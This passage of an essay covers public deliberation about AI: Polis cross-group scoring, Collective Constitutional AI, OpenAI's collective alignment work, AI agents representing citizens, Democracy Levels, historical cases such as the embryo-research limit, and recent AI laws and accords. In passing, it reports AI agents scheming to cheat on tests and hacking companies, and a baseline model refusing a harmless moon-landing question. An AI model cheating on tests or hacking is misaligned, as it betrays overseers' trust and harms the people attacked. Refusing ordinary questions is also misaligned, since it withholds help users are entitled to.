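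The software keeps the votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Few people vote on every statement, so many cells are empty, and the software fills them with estimates. It then places the participants on a flat map using *principal component analysis*, which finds the two directions in which they differ most. People who vote alike end up close together.

Polis divides the map into groups using *k-means clustering*. This method places a chosen number of centres on the map, assigns each person to the nearest centre, and adjusts the centres until people are as close to them as possible overall. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes how the software tries two to five groups and picks the number that gives the best-separated groups. Each group consists of people who vote alike, whatever their age or party.

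Polis then scores each statement by how widely the groups agree with it. For each group, it estimates the probability that a random member would agree as

(agree + 1) / (votes + 2)

and multiplies the estimates for all the groups together. The added 1 and 2 keep a handful of votes from counting for too much. A statement with no votes gets 1/2, and a statement whose only vote is "agree" gets 2/3 instead of a perfect 1.

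Suppose there are two groups, and 100 people in the first and 50 in the second vote on statements X and Y.

| | Group one | Group two | Overall agreement | Cross-group score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement X | 90 of 100 agree: 91/102 ≈ 0.89 | 10 of 50 agree: 11/52 ≈ 0.21 | 67% | 0.19 |
| Statement Y | 65 of 100 agree: 66/102 ≈ 0.65 | 33 of 50 agree: 34/52 ≈ 0.65 | 65% | 0.42 |

X wins the ordinary count by two votes, but Y's cross-group score is more than twice as high. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* describes the cross-group score as a way to counter the "tyranny of the majority", since even one small group united against a statement can keep that statement's score low.

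Whether a small group *should* have that power depends on who is in it. If X would ban software that wrongly rejects tenants, and group two consists of landlords who save money by using it, the score protects the landlords. The formula treats vulnerable and privileged minorities alike. It also tends to give high scores to statements that few people could object to, such as "AI should be safe", although choosing among ends usually means disappointing someone.

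### How the grouping can change the winner

The score depends heavily on where the software draws the boundaries between groups. If it had divided the same 150 people differently, X might have had the support of 67 out of 100 in one group and 33 out of 50 in the other, while Y still had 65 and 33. X would then score about 0.44 and beat Y, although nobody had changed a vote. The score also depends on the number of groups. A statement with 80% support in every group scores about 0.64 with two groups and 0.33 with five.

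*Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) objects that the grouping method uses principal component analysis, which was not designed for yes-or-no data, and that its clustering can leave some people in a group whose centre is far from their own views. The method may therefore place someone with unusual opinions about AI in a group that doesn't represent her.

*The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) finds a problem with multiplication as well. For example, a statement might have the support of 60 people out of 100, who are divided into a group of 70 and a group of 30. If 60% of each group supports it, the score (leaving out the added 1 and 2) is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. But if only 30 of the 70 support it and all 30 of the smaller group do, the score rises to 0.43, even though most of the larger group now rejects the statement. Remesh, a similar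 platform, uses the lowest level of support in any group instead, so it would score the even split higher.

Blair and colleagues prefer measures that don't rely on a single division. One of these scores a statement higher the more its supporters disagree on other statements. For example, two supporters who voted differently on six out of ten statements contribute 0.6. In their experiments, this measure was considerably less sensitive to missing votes than the one Polis uses. The score still depends on which statements people write, so if they write twenty about privacy and one about jobs, disagreements about privacy will count for more.

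The convener also shapes the result by choosing the opening statements, deciding which new ones to accept and controlling who hears about the exercise. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, studied 119 Polis conversations with at least 100 participants each, and found that participants had access to less than half of the statements. People voted on more statements when the number left seemed manageable. Nobody could reproduce the final groups from the votes alone, partly because the software starts each calculation from the previous result. Gelauff recommends that conveners reanalyse the complete data at the end, which would be wise before anyone reports that the public has divided into, say, three camps on AI.

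Conveners can add the discussion that Polis lacks. vTaiwan, a Taiwanese public consultation project, used Polis on AI regulation and found five opinion groups. In its procedure, participants then meet to discuss the most divisive statements, and they vote on them before and after the discussion using a five-point scale. A rise in agreement is ambiguous, because people may have heard a good argument or just given in to the majority. But they have at least had to listen to one another's reasons, which Polis alone doesn't require.

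### What people have been asked about AI

In 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) created *alignment assemblies* to find out how public input could shape AI development. In one of them, CIP and Anthropic invited about 1,000 Americans to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023).

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) reports that the 1,002 participants resembled American adults in age, gender, income and region. But the organisers screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because a pilot without this screening had produced poor data. Participants contributed 1,127 statements, and 275 remained after the organisers removed duplicates and statements that were nonsensical, offensive or irrelevant. Participants cast 38,252 votes, so the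 average person voted on fewer than 40 of the 275 statements.

Polis found two groups. The organisers ranked the statements by cross-group score and kept the top ones until they had 95 separate ideas, to match the number in Anthropic's own list of principles. The cut-off was 0.723, so a statement equally popular in both groups needed about 85% support in each. They then reworded the statements as instructions for training, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful".

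To test whether the public's principles made a difference, the researchers trained two models that were identical except that one used the public's principles and the other used Anthropic's. The two lists overlapped by roughly half, but the public's emphasized impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities more. The models did equally well at language and mathematics. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, with a comparatively large reduction for disability. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained at length why scientists believe the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

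These are real effects on an actual model, but Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure how closely it followed its principles. They also left conflicts between principles for the model to resolve. That is a large gap, because almost everyone can support both honesty and kindness when they don't have to choose between them.

OpenAI's Democratic Inputs programme funded a wider range of experiments. In 2023 it gave ten teams $100,000 each to design ways for the public to take part, and required tests with at least 500 people. Moats and Ganguly (2024), in *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?*, found that nearly all the teams used variations on Polis to produce general principles for a language model. The Case Law team instead had people choose between a model's responses to specific situations, such as a guest who refuses to leave an apartment. The Ubuntu-AI team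 worked with African artists on an image generator that would trace its pictures to the artists whose work it drew on, so they could be credited and paid.

OpenAI's later work did change its policies. For *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts and ranked four possible answers per prompt. OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposals, deferred others and set some aside, but did not check the final wording with the participants.

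In follow-up work, OpenAI had people rate criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10 and write their own. Participants never saw the criteria that others wrote. This method can reveal what individuals prefer, but it is not deliberation, because nobody encounters anyone else's reasons.

In 2023, Meta held a community forum with Stanford University in which about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States deliberated on how AI chatbots should treat their users. Two smaller advisory panels discussed AI more broadly. In Britain, the People's Panel on AI brought 11 people to public events around the government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 and invited their recommendations. In early 2024, while Belgium held the presidency of the Council of the European Union, it convened 60 people over three weekends to discuss the future of AI in the EU.

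| Exercise | What people were invited to decide | Were they asked what AI should be for? |
|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | Which rules a chatbot should follow | No |
| Democratic Inputs | Mostly how a language model should behave | Mostly no; Ubuntu-AI began from one community's needs |
| OpenAI's collective alignment work | Which answers are best, and why | No |
| Meta's community forum | How chatbots should treat their users | No |
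| vTaiwan on AI | How to regulate AI | Partly, since rules can exclude some uses |
| People's Panel on AI | What governments and others should do about AI | Partly |
| Belgian citizens' panel | What Europe should want from AI | Largely |

Almost all the exercises that companies ran or funded took the product as given. This is understandable, because a company with a chatbot needs to know how it should behave and can easily use the answers. Participants may also have cared more about a chatbot they could try than about the purpose of a research field. But their answers can't support a claim that the public endorses AGI or any other goal, because nobody asked them about that.

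### Participation without influence

Marci Harris, of the civic technology organisation POPVOX, argues that a process isn't democratic unless its results are binding, and that exercises with nothing at stake are merely "market research". Moats and Ganguly report this criticism of OpenAI's Democratic Inputs, whose results were not binding. They add that many teams felt OpenAI wasn't very interested in the results, though the teams also found that it didn't try to steer them.

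One reply is that a pilot has to come before anything binding, because nobody should hand a decision to a procedure that might not work. Another is that non-binding advice can still have influence, as the changes to the Model Spec show. OpenAI also had reasons for rejecting some proposals, since people who rank individual answers can't see whether a permissive rule would let someone manipulate millions of users.

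These replies are fair, but the company still chose the prompts, judged the proposals and decided which of its rules were open to change. It acknowledges that the public's proposals were less likely to succeed when they concerned rules higher in its hierarchy. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents collective alignment as a way to help keep humanity in control of how AI behaves, but advice that the company can decline may not be enough to do that.

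Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, would involve the public much earlier. They identify the decisions at each stage of an AI system's development that affect other people, such as which data to collect and what to train the system to do. The first decision is whether anyone should build the system for that use at all. The public may conclude that the best solution doesn't involve technology, an answer that none of the chatbot exercises could have produced. They also note that people already contribute to AI without any say in it, for example by writing online reviews that end up as training data.

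The proposal doesn't require everyone to have an opinion on every technical choice. A patient may not know which design a hospital's model should use, but she can have views about whether it must be able to explain its decisions. Organisations with more expertise could represent her on the details. How much authority a public process should have is a separate question. The Democracy Levels Framework classifies processes by how much authority they have.

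### Local knowledge and unequal voices

Moats and Ganguly also object that a procedure designed for very large numbers of people loses the details that make their answers useful. They held a small, informal focus group with teachers in Kolkata, recruited through personal contacts, and had ChatGPT write quiz questions. The teachers didn't mind an example about a quick brown fox, which Moats and Ganguly had expected them to dislike as too Western. When ChatGPT offered a sentence about the festival of Durga Puja instead, the teachers laughed, and Moats and Ganguly couldn't tell whether they laughed because it was charming or because it was clumsy.

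One teacher worried that ChatGPT might give similar questions to teachers all over the country, so that students could predict the quiz questions. The researchers had not thought of this. A vote on general principles would probably not have revealed it either, because the problem came up only when the teachers tried the tool and then discussed it.

A single focus group or a handful of teachers is too small a sample to show how often this happens or to represent a country. Organisers could therefore start with local groups that try a system and describe the problems they find, then put those problems to a larger public. Participants could also vote on specific cases, as in the Case Law project, because a principle such as respecting the wisdom of elders may win universal support but not help anyone make a decision.

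Some people also have more influence than others once a discussion begins. A confident lawyer may persuade her group because she is used to arguing, even if the cleaner opposite her knows more about how automation has changed his work. Facilitators, private votes and a rule that everyone speaks once before anyone speaks twice help reduce this imbalance. Polis removes interruptions and the influence of social status, but it still favors people who write well in 140 characters, and people who never hear about the exercise can't take part. The screening in Collective Constitutional AI had a similar drawback. It made sense for collecting rules for a chatbot, but people who never read about AI will also live with its effects, so they should have a say in the ends of AI.

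Enríquez and colleagues think AI could help here by translating, explaining technical arguments, moderating abuse and summarising thousands of contributions. In one system, the Habermas Machine, a language model drafts a group statement from people's opinions and criticisms. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants often prefer its drafts to those of human mediators. But summaries by language models often underrepresent minority views. One of the Democratic Inputs teams found its AI moderators too deferential to press participants on difficult questions, and another found that satisfaction with the process varied with how much participants already trusted AI. This dependence on trust is a particular problem when the topic is AI, because the people with the strongest objections may refuse to talk to an AI moderator.

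### AI agents that stand in for people

Anthis and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, go further and propose that an AI agent interview you about your views and then represent you in a discussion with other people's agents. You could then take part in far more decisions, including technical ones you have no time to study and confidential ones where a company can't show you the evidence.

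Anthis and colleagues first tested the idea on simulated people. When agents had to write a policy on AI swarms, they all agreed at the earliest opportunity. The researchers therefore had them divide a budget among four priorities instead, so that more for one meant less for another. For privacy, the priorities were consent, limits on government surveillance, collecting less data, and personal ownership of data. In 5,947 of these budget discussions, agents had more influence on the final budget when instructed to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state their preferences in numbers. Agents also had more influence when they spoke later, and those based on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those based on the other four models.

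So a person with a stronger model, or a better idea of how to instruct it, would have more influence, whatever the merits of her views. This is a new form of the old problem of unequal voice. Organisers could give everyone the same model and the same number of words, but if pushy instructions work, everyone would still have a reason to use them.

Next, 746 Americans tried three procedures, each on a different AI safety topic. In one they joined a discussion with four AI agents, in another they sent an agent to represent them, and in the third they gave their views to a single AI model that wrote the budget alone. They rated these 7.6, 6.9 and 6.1 out of 10. Anthis and colleagues report that sending a representative closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between using the single model and taking part directly. That figure comes from a longer questionnaire, and the share is about half on the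 simple ratings above. Eighty per cent of the participants were moderately or extremely worried that someone could manipulate the agents.

The study didn't include a discussion among people. When asked to imagine one, participants split evenly on whether they would prefer it to sending an agent. Few of them had probably had much experience with either, so this doesn't establish that agents would be a good substitute for a mini-public. The question was somewhat closer to the ends of AI than a question about a chatbot's manners would be, because participants were setting priorities, but they had to choose from a list the researchers had written.

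Enríquez and colleagues oppose substitution on principle, arguing that the benefits of deliberation, including greater empathy and changes of mind, require people to take part themselves. The experiment gives this some support, though less than one might expect. Participants changed their own budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they joined the discussion and by 13.9 when an agent represented them. Some of both changes may be noise, since people often give slightly different answers when asked the same question twice. Anthis and colleagues themselves recommend using agents to amplify human input rather than to replace it.

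The case for agents is strongest for decisions that most people lack the expertise or access to take part in, such as a confidential decision about a security flaw. It is much weaker for deciding what AI should be for, which depends mainly on what people want. Many people will not know what they want until they have heard what others need. There is also a conflict of interest if the agents run on models from companies whose plans are under discussion. A citizen who doubts that anyone should build more powerful AI would have to trust one of those companies' products to argue her case.

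## From deliberation to decisions that bind the builders

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic trained a research model on a list of chatbot rules chosen by about 1,000 Americans in 2023, and later used one clause from the list to train a model that it released. That is more influence than many public consultations have had, but Anthropic was free to use the whole list or none of it. If the public is to decide what AI is for, it needs some way to hold companies to its decision.

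### How much power a process hands over

The *Democracy Levels* framework by Ovadya and colleagues sorts public processes by how much of a decision the original decision-maker gives up. The idea comes from the levels for self-driving cars, in which control passes in steps from the driver to the software. The table uses their example of a company's rules on using AI to persuade people.

| Level | What the public process does | Rules on persuasion |
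|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The company writes them alone |
| 1 | Informs | The company reads the public's recommendations and writes the rules |
| 2 | Specifies | The public writes the rules, and the company adopts them unless it uses a veto procedure fixed in advance |
| 3 | Binds | The company must adopt the public's rules if they are feasible |
| 4 | Starts automatically | A binding process begins whenever a condition is met, such as the planned release of a new model |
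| 5 | Governs itself | Public bodies also decide when and how such processes run |

Ovadya and colleagues place Anthropic's exercise at the step from level 0 to level 1. It would have reached level 2 if Anthropic had fixed in advance how it would merge, reword and reject statements, and level 3 if it had promised to adopt the result. The levels differ in what the company commits to beforehand, so the same people could have cast the same votes at any of them. Meta's community forums are also at level 1, and OpenAI's collective alignment work seems to be too, since OpenAI chose which proposals to adopt.

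The highest-level existing example is Meta's Oversight Board, which makes binding decisions about whether individual posts stay up. Ovadya and colleagues put those decisions at level 4 and the board's advice on general policy at level 1, but Meta didn't design the board to represent the public. A process can have a lot of power and still be unrepresentative or badly informed, so they assess quality separately. They warn against giving more power to a process that isn't good enough, because everyone may then be bound by a bad decision.

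The levels also don't measure how important a decision is. A company could put its chatbot's tone at level 5 and the decision whether to build AGI at level 0. Ovadya and colleagues take no fixed position on which decisions should be democratic, but they think the moral case is stronger when a decision affects third parties who can't easily opt out, and when its effects are large enough to justify the cost of the process. A plan to build systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work seems to meet these conditions easily, but the company exercises described earlier didn't include it.

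Some critics would leave all this to governments, but Ovadya and colleagues answer that companies have more of the relevant information and can act faster, and that governments aren't always democratic either. However, a company may later undo a commitment it has made. OpenAI and Microsoft rewrote their signed contract about AGI when both wanted to. A company may not even need anyone else's consent to change a promise it has only made to the public.

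### Where in development the public could come in

Bachmann and colleagues apply *social choice theory*, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, to the problem. After the choice of whether to build a system, they find openings for collective input in its data, labels, model design, training objectives and fine-tuning, in the decision to deploy it, and in its behaviour in use.

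Deliberation has the most force when it connects the first decision about a system to the decision to deploy it. Before development starts, the affected groups agree on tests and thresholds that the finished system must meet. For example, they might allow a program that filters job applications only if its rejection rates for equally qualified men and women differ by no more than a set amount.

Suppose five groups propose limits of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 percentage points. The average and the median (the middle value) are both 3. If the last group exaggerates and demands 30, the average rises to 8, but the median is still 3. Bachmann and colleagues therefore suggest procedures based on the median, which limit the influence of outliers and strategic voting. The median does not protect against someone who splits one group into three to get more votes. Bachmann and colleagues think a democratic process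 should also settle how much weight each group gets, perhaps through a council with expert advisers.

Under this arrangement, everyone knows the criterion before seeing the result, which was not the case with the AGI panel. It suits a program with one purpose. For general-purpose systems, Bachmann and colleagues would require a separate authorisation for each use. But a company usually trains a general model before anyone has proposed most of its uses, so the public could refuse every bad use and still never get to vote on whether to build the model. Bachmann and colleagues also don't say who would make a company comply, since their aim is to analyse collective decisions, not to design institutions.

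### The fourteen-day limit

The British debate over embryo research shows how a limit reached through deliberation can become law. In 1978 Louise Brown became the first baby born through in vitro fertilisation, in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body. Researchers could now use the technique to study living human embryos. In 1982 the government appointed a 16-member committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to consider what the law should allow. Its members included people from law, social work and theology as well as doctors and scientists.

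The members couldn't agree on the moral status of an embryo. In their 1984 report, a majority nevertheless recommended letting licensed researchers study an embryo for up to 14 days after fertilisation, and making it a crime to continue after that. The *primitive streak*, the first sign of the body's axis, appears around the fifteenth day. Three members dissented because they opposed all such research, and four others opposed creating embryos for research.

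Parliament took six years to act. In 1985 a bill to ban the research won a large majority in its first main vote in the House of Commons but ran out of time. Meanwhile, the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists ran a voluntary licensing scheme. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990 made the 14-day limit law and created an authority to issue licences and inspect laboratories.

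Biology didn't determine the 14-day limit on embryo research. Someone who thinks an embryo is a person from conception will find it far too long, and someone who cares only about the capacity to feel pain may find it too short. But people who disagree about embryos can still agree on whether 14 days have passed, and Warnock defended the limit on the grounds that everyone can count to fourteen.

The limit was also easy to accept, because nobody could then keep an embryo alive in the laboratory for that long. Researchers got close only in 2016, when two teams grew embryos for 12 or 13 days. Some scientists have since asked for a longer limit, and the British licensing authority has proposed 28 days. For most of its history, then, the rule forbade something researchers could not do anyway, so we know less about how well it holds when they have a strong reason to break it.

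### Biologists at Asilomar, and a city council

In 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg publicly asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments with *recombinant DNA*, which combines genetic material from different organisms, because they worried about accidentally creating dangerous microbes. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated risk, and that the most dangerous experiments should wait.

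Journalists attended Asilomar, but the public had no vote. The organisers limited the discussion to laboratory safety, leaving out biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people. The biologists were therefore deciding how to do the research safely, not what it should be for.

Their agreement had no legal force, but in 1976 the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, issued similar guidelines. Laboratories had to follow them to receive its funding, though a private company that took none could ignore them.

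Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, went further. In 1976 its council halted the riskier experiments and asked a board of local residents, who were not specialists in the field, to study the question. After months of hearings, the board recommended allowing the research with some extra safeguards, and in 1977 the council put such rules into local law. The residents' conclusion was quite close to the experts', but the law also covered companies, which the funding rules didn't reach.

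### A national debate and a cancelled balloon

In the summer of 2003, the British government sponsored *GM Nation?*, a debate about whether to grow genetically modified crops. An independent board ran hundreds of public meetings and received about 37,000 questionnaires. People who come to meetings about GM crops usually have strong opinions, so the board also recruited 77 people who had not been involved in the issue. They met in small groups, spent two weeks finding out more, and met again.

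More than half of those who returned questionnaires did not want GM crops grown in Britain under any circumstances. The recruited groups were less hostile at first. As they learned more, they became more willing to accept that GM crops might have some benefits, but also more worried about the risks.

The government had promised to listen and to respond publicly, which is level 1 in Ovadya and colleagues' scheme. In March 2004 it replied that there was no scientific case for a complete ban, and it agreed in principle that one type of maize could be grown, subject to conditions. Companies had already applied to sell GM seeds, and European rules required decisions on those applications to be based on evidence of harm. A general dislike of the technology therefore gave the government little legal basis for refusing. Bayer, which owned the maize, then withdrew it, complaining that the conditions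 made it uneconomic, so opponents got much of what they wanted even though the debate had given them no right to it.

The review of a research project called SPICE had more power, but over a much smaller decision. The project's scientists were studying whether particles sprayed high in the atmosphere could cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight. In 2011 they planned to test the equipment by pumping a small amount of water through a one-kilometre hose held up by a balloon. The water was harmless, but the test would have been a step towards a technology that could alter the planet's climate.

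The research council that funded the project made the test depend on a *stage-gate* review, in which a project can't enter its next stage until it meets set criteria. The review panel was satisfied that the team had dealt with the safety risks and would follow existing regulations. It wanted more work on how the team would explain the project's purpose, review possible future uses, and find out what the public and other interested groups thought. The council postponed the test. In 2012 the project's leader, Matthew Watson, cancelled it, citing the lack of rules for such experiments and a patent application that raised concerns about conflicts of interest. The laboratory and computer work continued.

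Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten used SPICE as the main case for their account of responsible innovation. It is a good example of responsiveness because the project did change. But the panel itself didn't cancel the test, and campaigners had also been demanding that it stop, so we can't tell how much the review achieved on its own.

### What made a decision hold

Each decision that held was backed by someone who could penalise researchers or stop their work. British embryologists could lose a licence or go to prison, American biologists could lose a grant, and the SPICE team needed its funder's permission to go ahead. The organisers of GM Nation? had no such power, and the government had not committed to following the result.

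It also helped when somebody could check compliance. An inspector can check an embryo's age, and a funder can see whether a laboratory has the required equipment. By contrast, a government told to "be cautious about GM crops" can approve almost any crop and call its decision cautious.

Timing also mattered, as Collingridge's dilemma predicts. The embryo limit came before anyone had a product or experiment that required growing an embryo past 14 days, while the GM debate came after companies had spent years developing seeds.

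How representative the deliberators were seems to have mattered much less. GM Nation? involved far more people than the Warnock committee but had less effect on the law. This gives some reason to doubt that a better mini-public would have more influence on companies. Four famous cases can't establish a general rule, and Parliament's vote gave the 14-day limit a democratic approval that no committee could. Still, these cases suggest that organisers of a deliberation about AI should know in advance who will enforce the result.

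### A call for a ban and a request for brakes

Two public appeals have tried to influence the companies that build the most advanced AI. The first is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both "broad scientific consensus" that people can build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in".

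The signatories are an unusual mix. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also lists Meghan, the Duchess of Sussex, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. More than 71,000 people have signed. In the Future of Life Institute's press release, the organisers complain that companies are pursuing superintelligence without "broad public consent".

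The condition about public support makes this more than a safety demand, because the public could refuse superintelligence even if every expert thought it safe. But the text doesn't specify which public, how it would decide, or how much support counts as strong. The scientific condition is just as vague. If 80% of computer scientists thought a design safe and 20% thought it would kill everyone, people would disagree about whether that was a consensus. A legislature would have to settle these questions before it could enforce the ban, and some signatories would probably stop supporting the ban once it did.

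The second appeal came from 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, who published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They worried that AI systems might soon do AI research themselves, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results.

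The letter's signatories want a way to slow AI development to exist in case it is needed. They do not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that they turned to the government because no laboratory thinks it can slow down alone without falling behind, which is the competitive objection again.

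The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, praises this wording for letting people sign without agreeing on how bad the risks are or whether it is time to slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and the number of signatures soon rose to 1,224. According to a count quoted in the post, roughly 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff signed. These shares are a poor measure of opinion inside the companies, because they rely on employee numbers from LinkedIn and because people who fear for their jobs may agree but not sign. Nate Soares, who works on AI risk at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects in the same post that the cautious wording hides how serious the danger is, though that wording is probably also why both companies could support the letter.

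### How fast, and what for

Demands on AI builders can concern *pace*, meaning how quickly they build, or *purpose*, meaning what they build and why. Suppose a company plans to devote ten years and most of its computing power to building AGI. A law that makes it wait 90 days between models will only delay AGI, while a law that makes it use half its computing power for medical research may change what it builds without slowing its work.

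"Pacing the Frontier" is about the pace of AI progress. Its signatories would use any extra time to address emerging risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. These are all useful, but none involves reconsidering the goal. One signatory, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, wants democratic processes to decide the pace. But a public that controlled only the pace could keep voting to delay a system it didn't want and still have no way to ask for a different one.

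The Statement on Superintelligence is closer to a demand about purpose, since it would rule out pursuing superintelligence until the public agreed to it. It leaves other goals open. The organisers praise AI tools that could bring health and prosperity, but they don't say which tools should come first.

The difference came up again at the end of November 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined possible legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists mandatory risk assessments, independent tests with government power to block unsafe models, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop its successor. Amodei, who thinks stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, took its target as given and argued about its speed. Congressman Greg Casar disputed the target, replying that the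 country must ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control.

Slowing down can still help people who care about AI's purpose, because it gives them time to deliberate before companies have spent the money. But somebody has to organise the deliberation, or the extra months will go entirely to security work.

### What the polls asked

The Future of Life Institute also commissioned a poll of about 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, thezvi reports that 64% agreed with the statement and 5% supported the status quo. The institute describes the 64% slightly differently, as made up of people who think nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable and people who think nobody should ever develop it. Both groups oppose developing it now, but they would disagree if somebody produced a convincing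 proof of safety.

In Britain, YouGov surveyed 2,344 adults in January 2025 for ControlAI, another group that campaigns against superintelligence. Of those surveyed, 60% favoured banning the development of AI smarter than humans, and 87% wanted to require developers to prove their systems are safe before releasing them.

Both polls came from organisations that wanted the answer they got, though that doesn't make the figures false. The wording is a bigger concern, because it is hard to oppose waiting until something is safe, and a different question might mention the cures that a delay could postpone. Most respondents had probably never considered the matter for more than a few minutes. Deliberation is partly a way to find out whether people keep such answers after briefing and argument, as the recruited groups in GM Nation? tested theirs. Until somebody tries this with superintelligence,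 the polls are decent evidence that Americans and Britons are uneasy about the companies' target, but weak evidence of what they would choose after studying it.

### What the law counts

The laws that now bind AI companies need a trigger that courts can apply, and lawmakers have mostly chosen quantities that companies already record. The main one is training computation, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

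| Law | What triggers the duties | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| European Union's AI Act (2024), rules for the largest general-purpose models | A presumption of "systemic risk" above 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with extra duties for companies with annual revenue above $500 million | Publish safety information, report critical incidents |
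| New York's RAISE Act (in force from January 2027) | Also the scale of training and the size of the company | Similar to California's |

LLaMa-3.1-405B, one of the models that passed Jones and Bergen's Turing test, took about 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train. That is above the European threshold and below the Californian one, so one can work out which rules apply without deciding whether the model is intelligent.

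A limit set in operations has the same advantage as one set in days. People who disagree about AGI can agree on whether a training run has passed the threshold, and a company can know before it starts a run whether it will. But while an embryo takes about the same time to develop in every laboratory, AI developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same computation. They can also let a finished model reason for longer, which doesn't count as training. Lawmakers therefore have to update the threshold, and the European Commission can designate a model below it as having systemic risk.

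These laws regulate danger but not the companies' goals. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), from lawmakers behind three state laws, calls it a warning shot that AI agents have schemed to cheat on tests and hacked real companies. A company can comply with every duty in the table while pursuing AGI, profit or a cure for cancer. The AI Act does ban certain uses, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, with some exceptions, so it limits the ends debated earlier without choosing one.

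The laws also apply late. Constantin notes that the European Commission's powers to evaluate a model begin only once the model is on the market, and that the American government's review before release is voluntary and expressly not an approval. Yet the American government can evidently stop a release using older powers. Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, as Fortune (2026) reported, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. But these controls exist to protect national security and involve no public discussion of what the models are for.

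### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models, to have an internal team check that the monitoring works, to bring in an independent auditor, and to put a board committee in charge of the results.

The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it doesn't establish a common auditor or a single testing method. Two companies could therefore pass their audits under quite different standards. The accord's text, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*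 (2026), says it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law later.

Under the accord, companies should make sure that their technology "behaves as intended". An auditor can check this only after a company has decided what it intends, so the accord leaves the companies at level 0 on the question of goals. For example, a company that intends to build a system that replaces most office workers would keep its promise if the system did so reliably and without hacking anyone.

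The accord could still have a practical effect. A company that signs a public commitment and ignores it may lose customers or the trust of its staff, and Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that voluntary commitments can shape what people later regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign. The voluntary licensing scheme for embryo research operated until Parliament acted, but its members knew that Parliament might ban their work, which gave them a good reason to behave. As of early December, the accord was still voluntary, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

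### Three legal meanings of superintelligence

On the day of the accord, Trump also signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal communications, as the White House announced in its *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order didn't change any statute. Arnold & Porter explain that, for now, the new term means the same as "artificial intelligence" in existing federal law. The legal definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans.

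Six days earlier, Senator Bernie Sanders and Congressman Casar had introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, with a very different definition. The definition in their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across a broad range of domains" and any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The verdicts in the table's last column are interpretations.

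| Where the term appears | What it covers | What would count |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order | Whatever federal law already calls AI | Probably a spam filter |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Matching or exceeding people across a broad range of tasks, or being able to disempower humanity | Arguably GPT-6 Astra |
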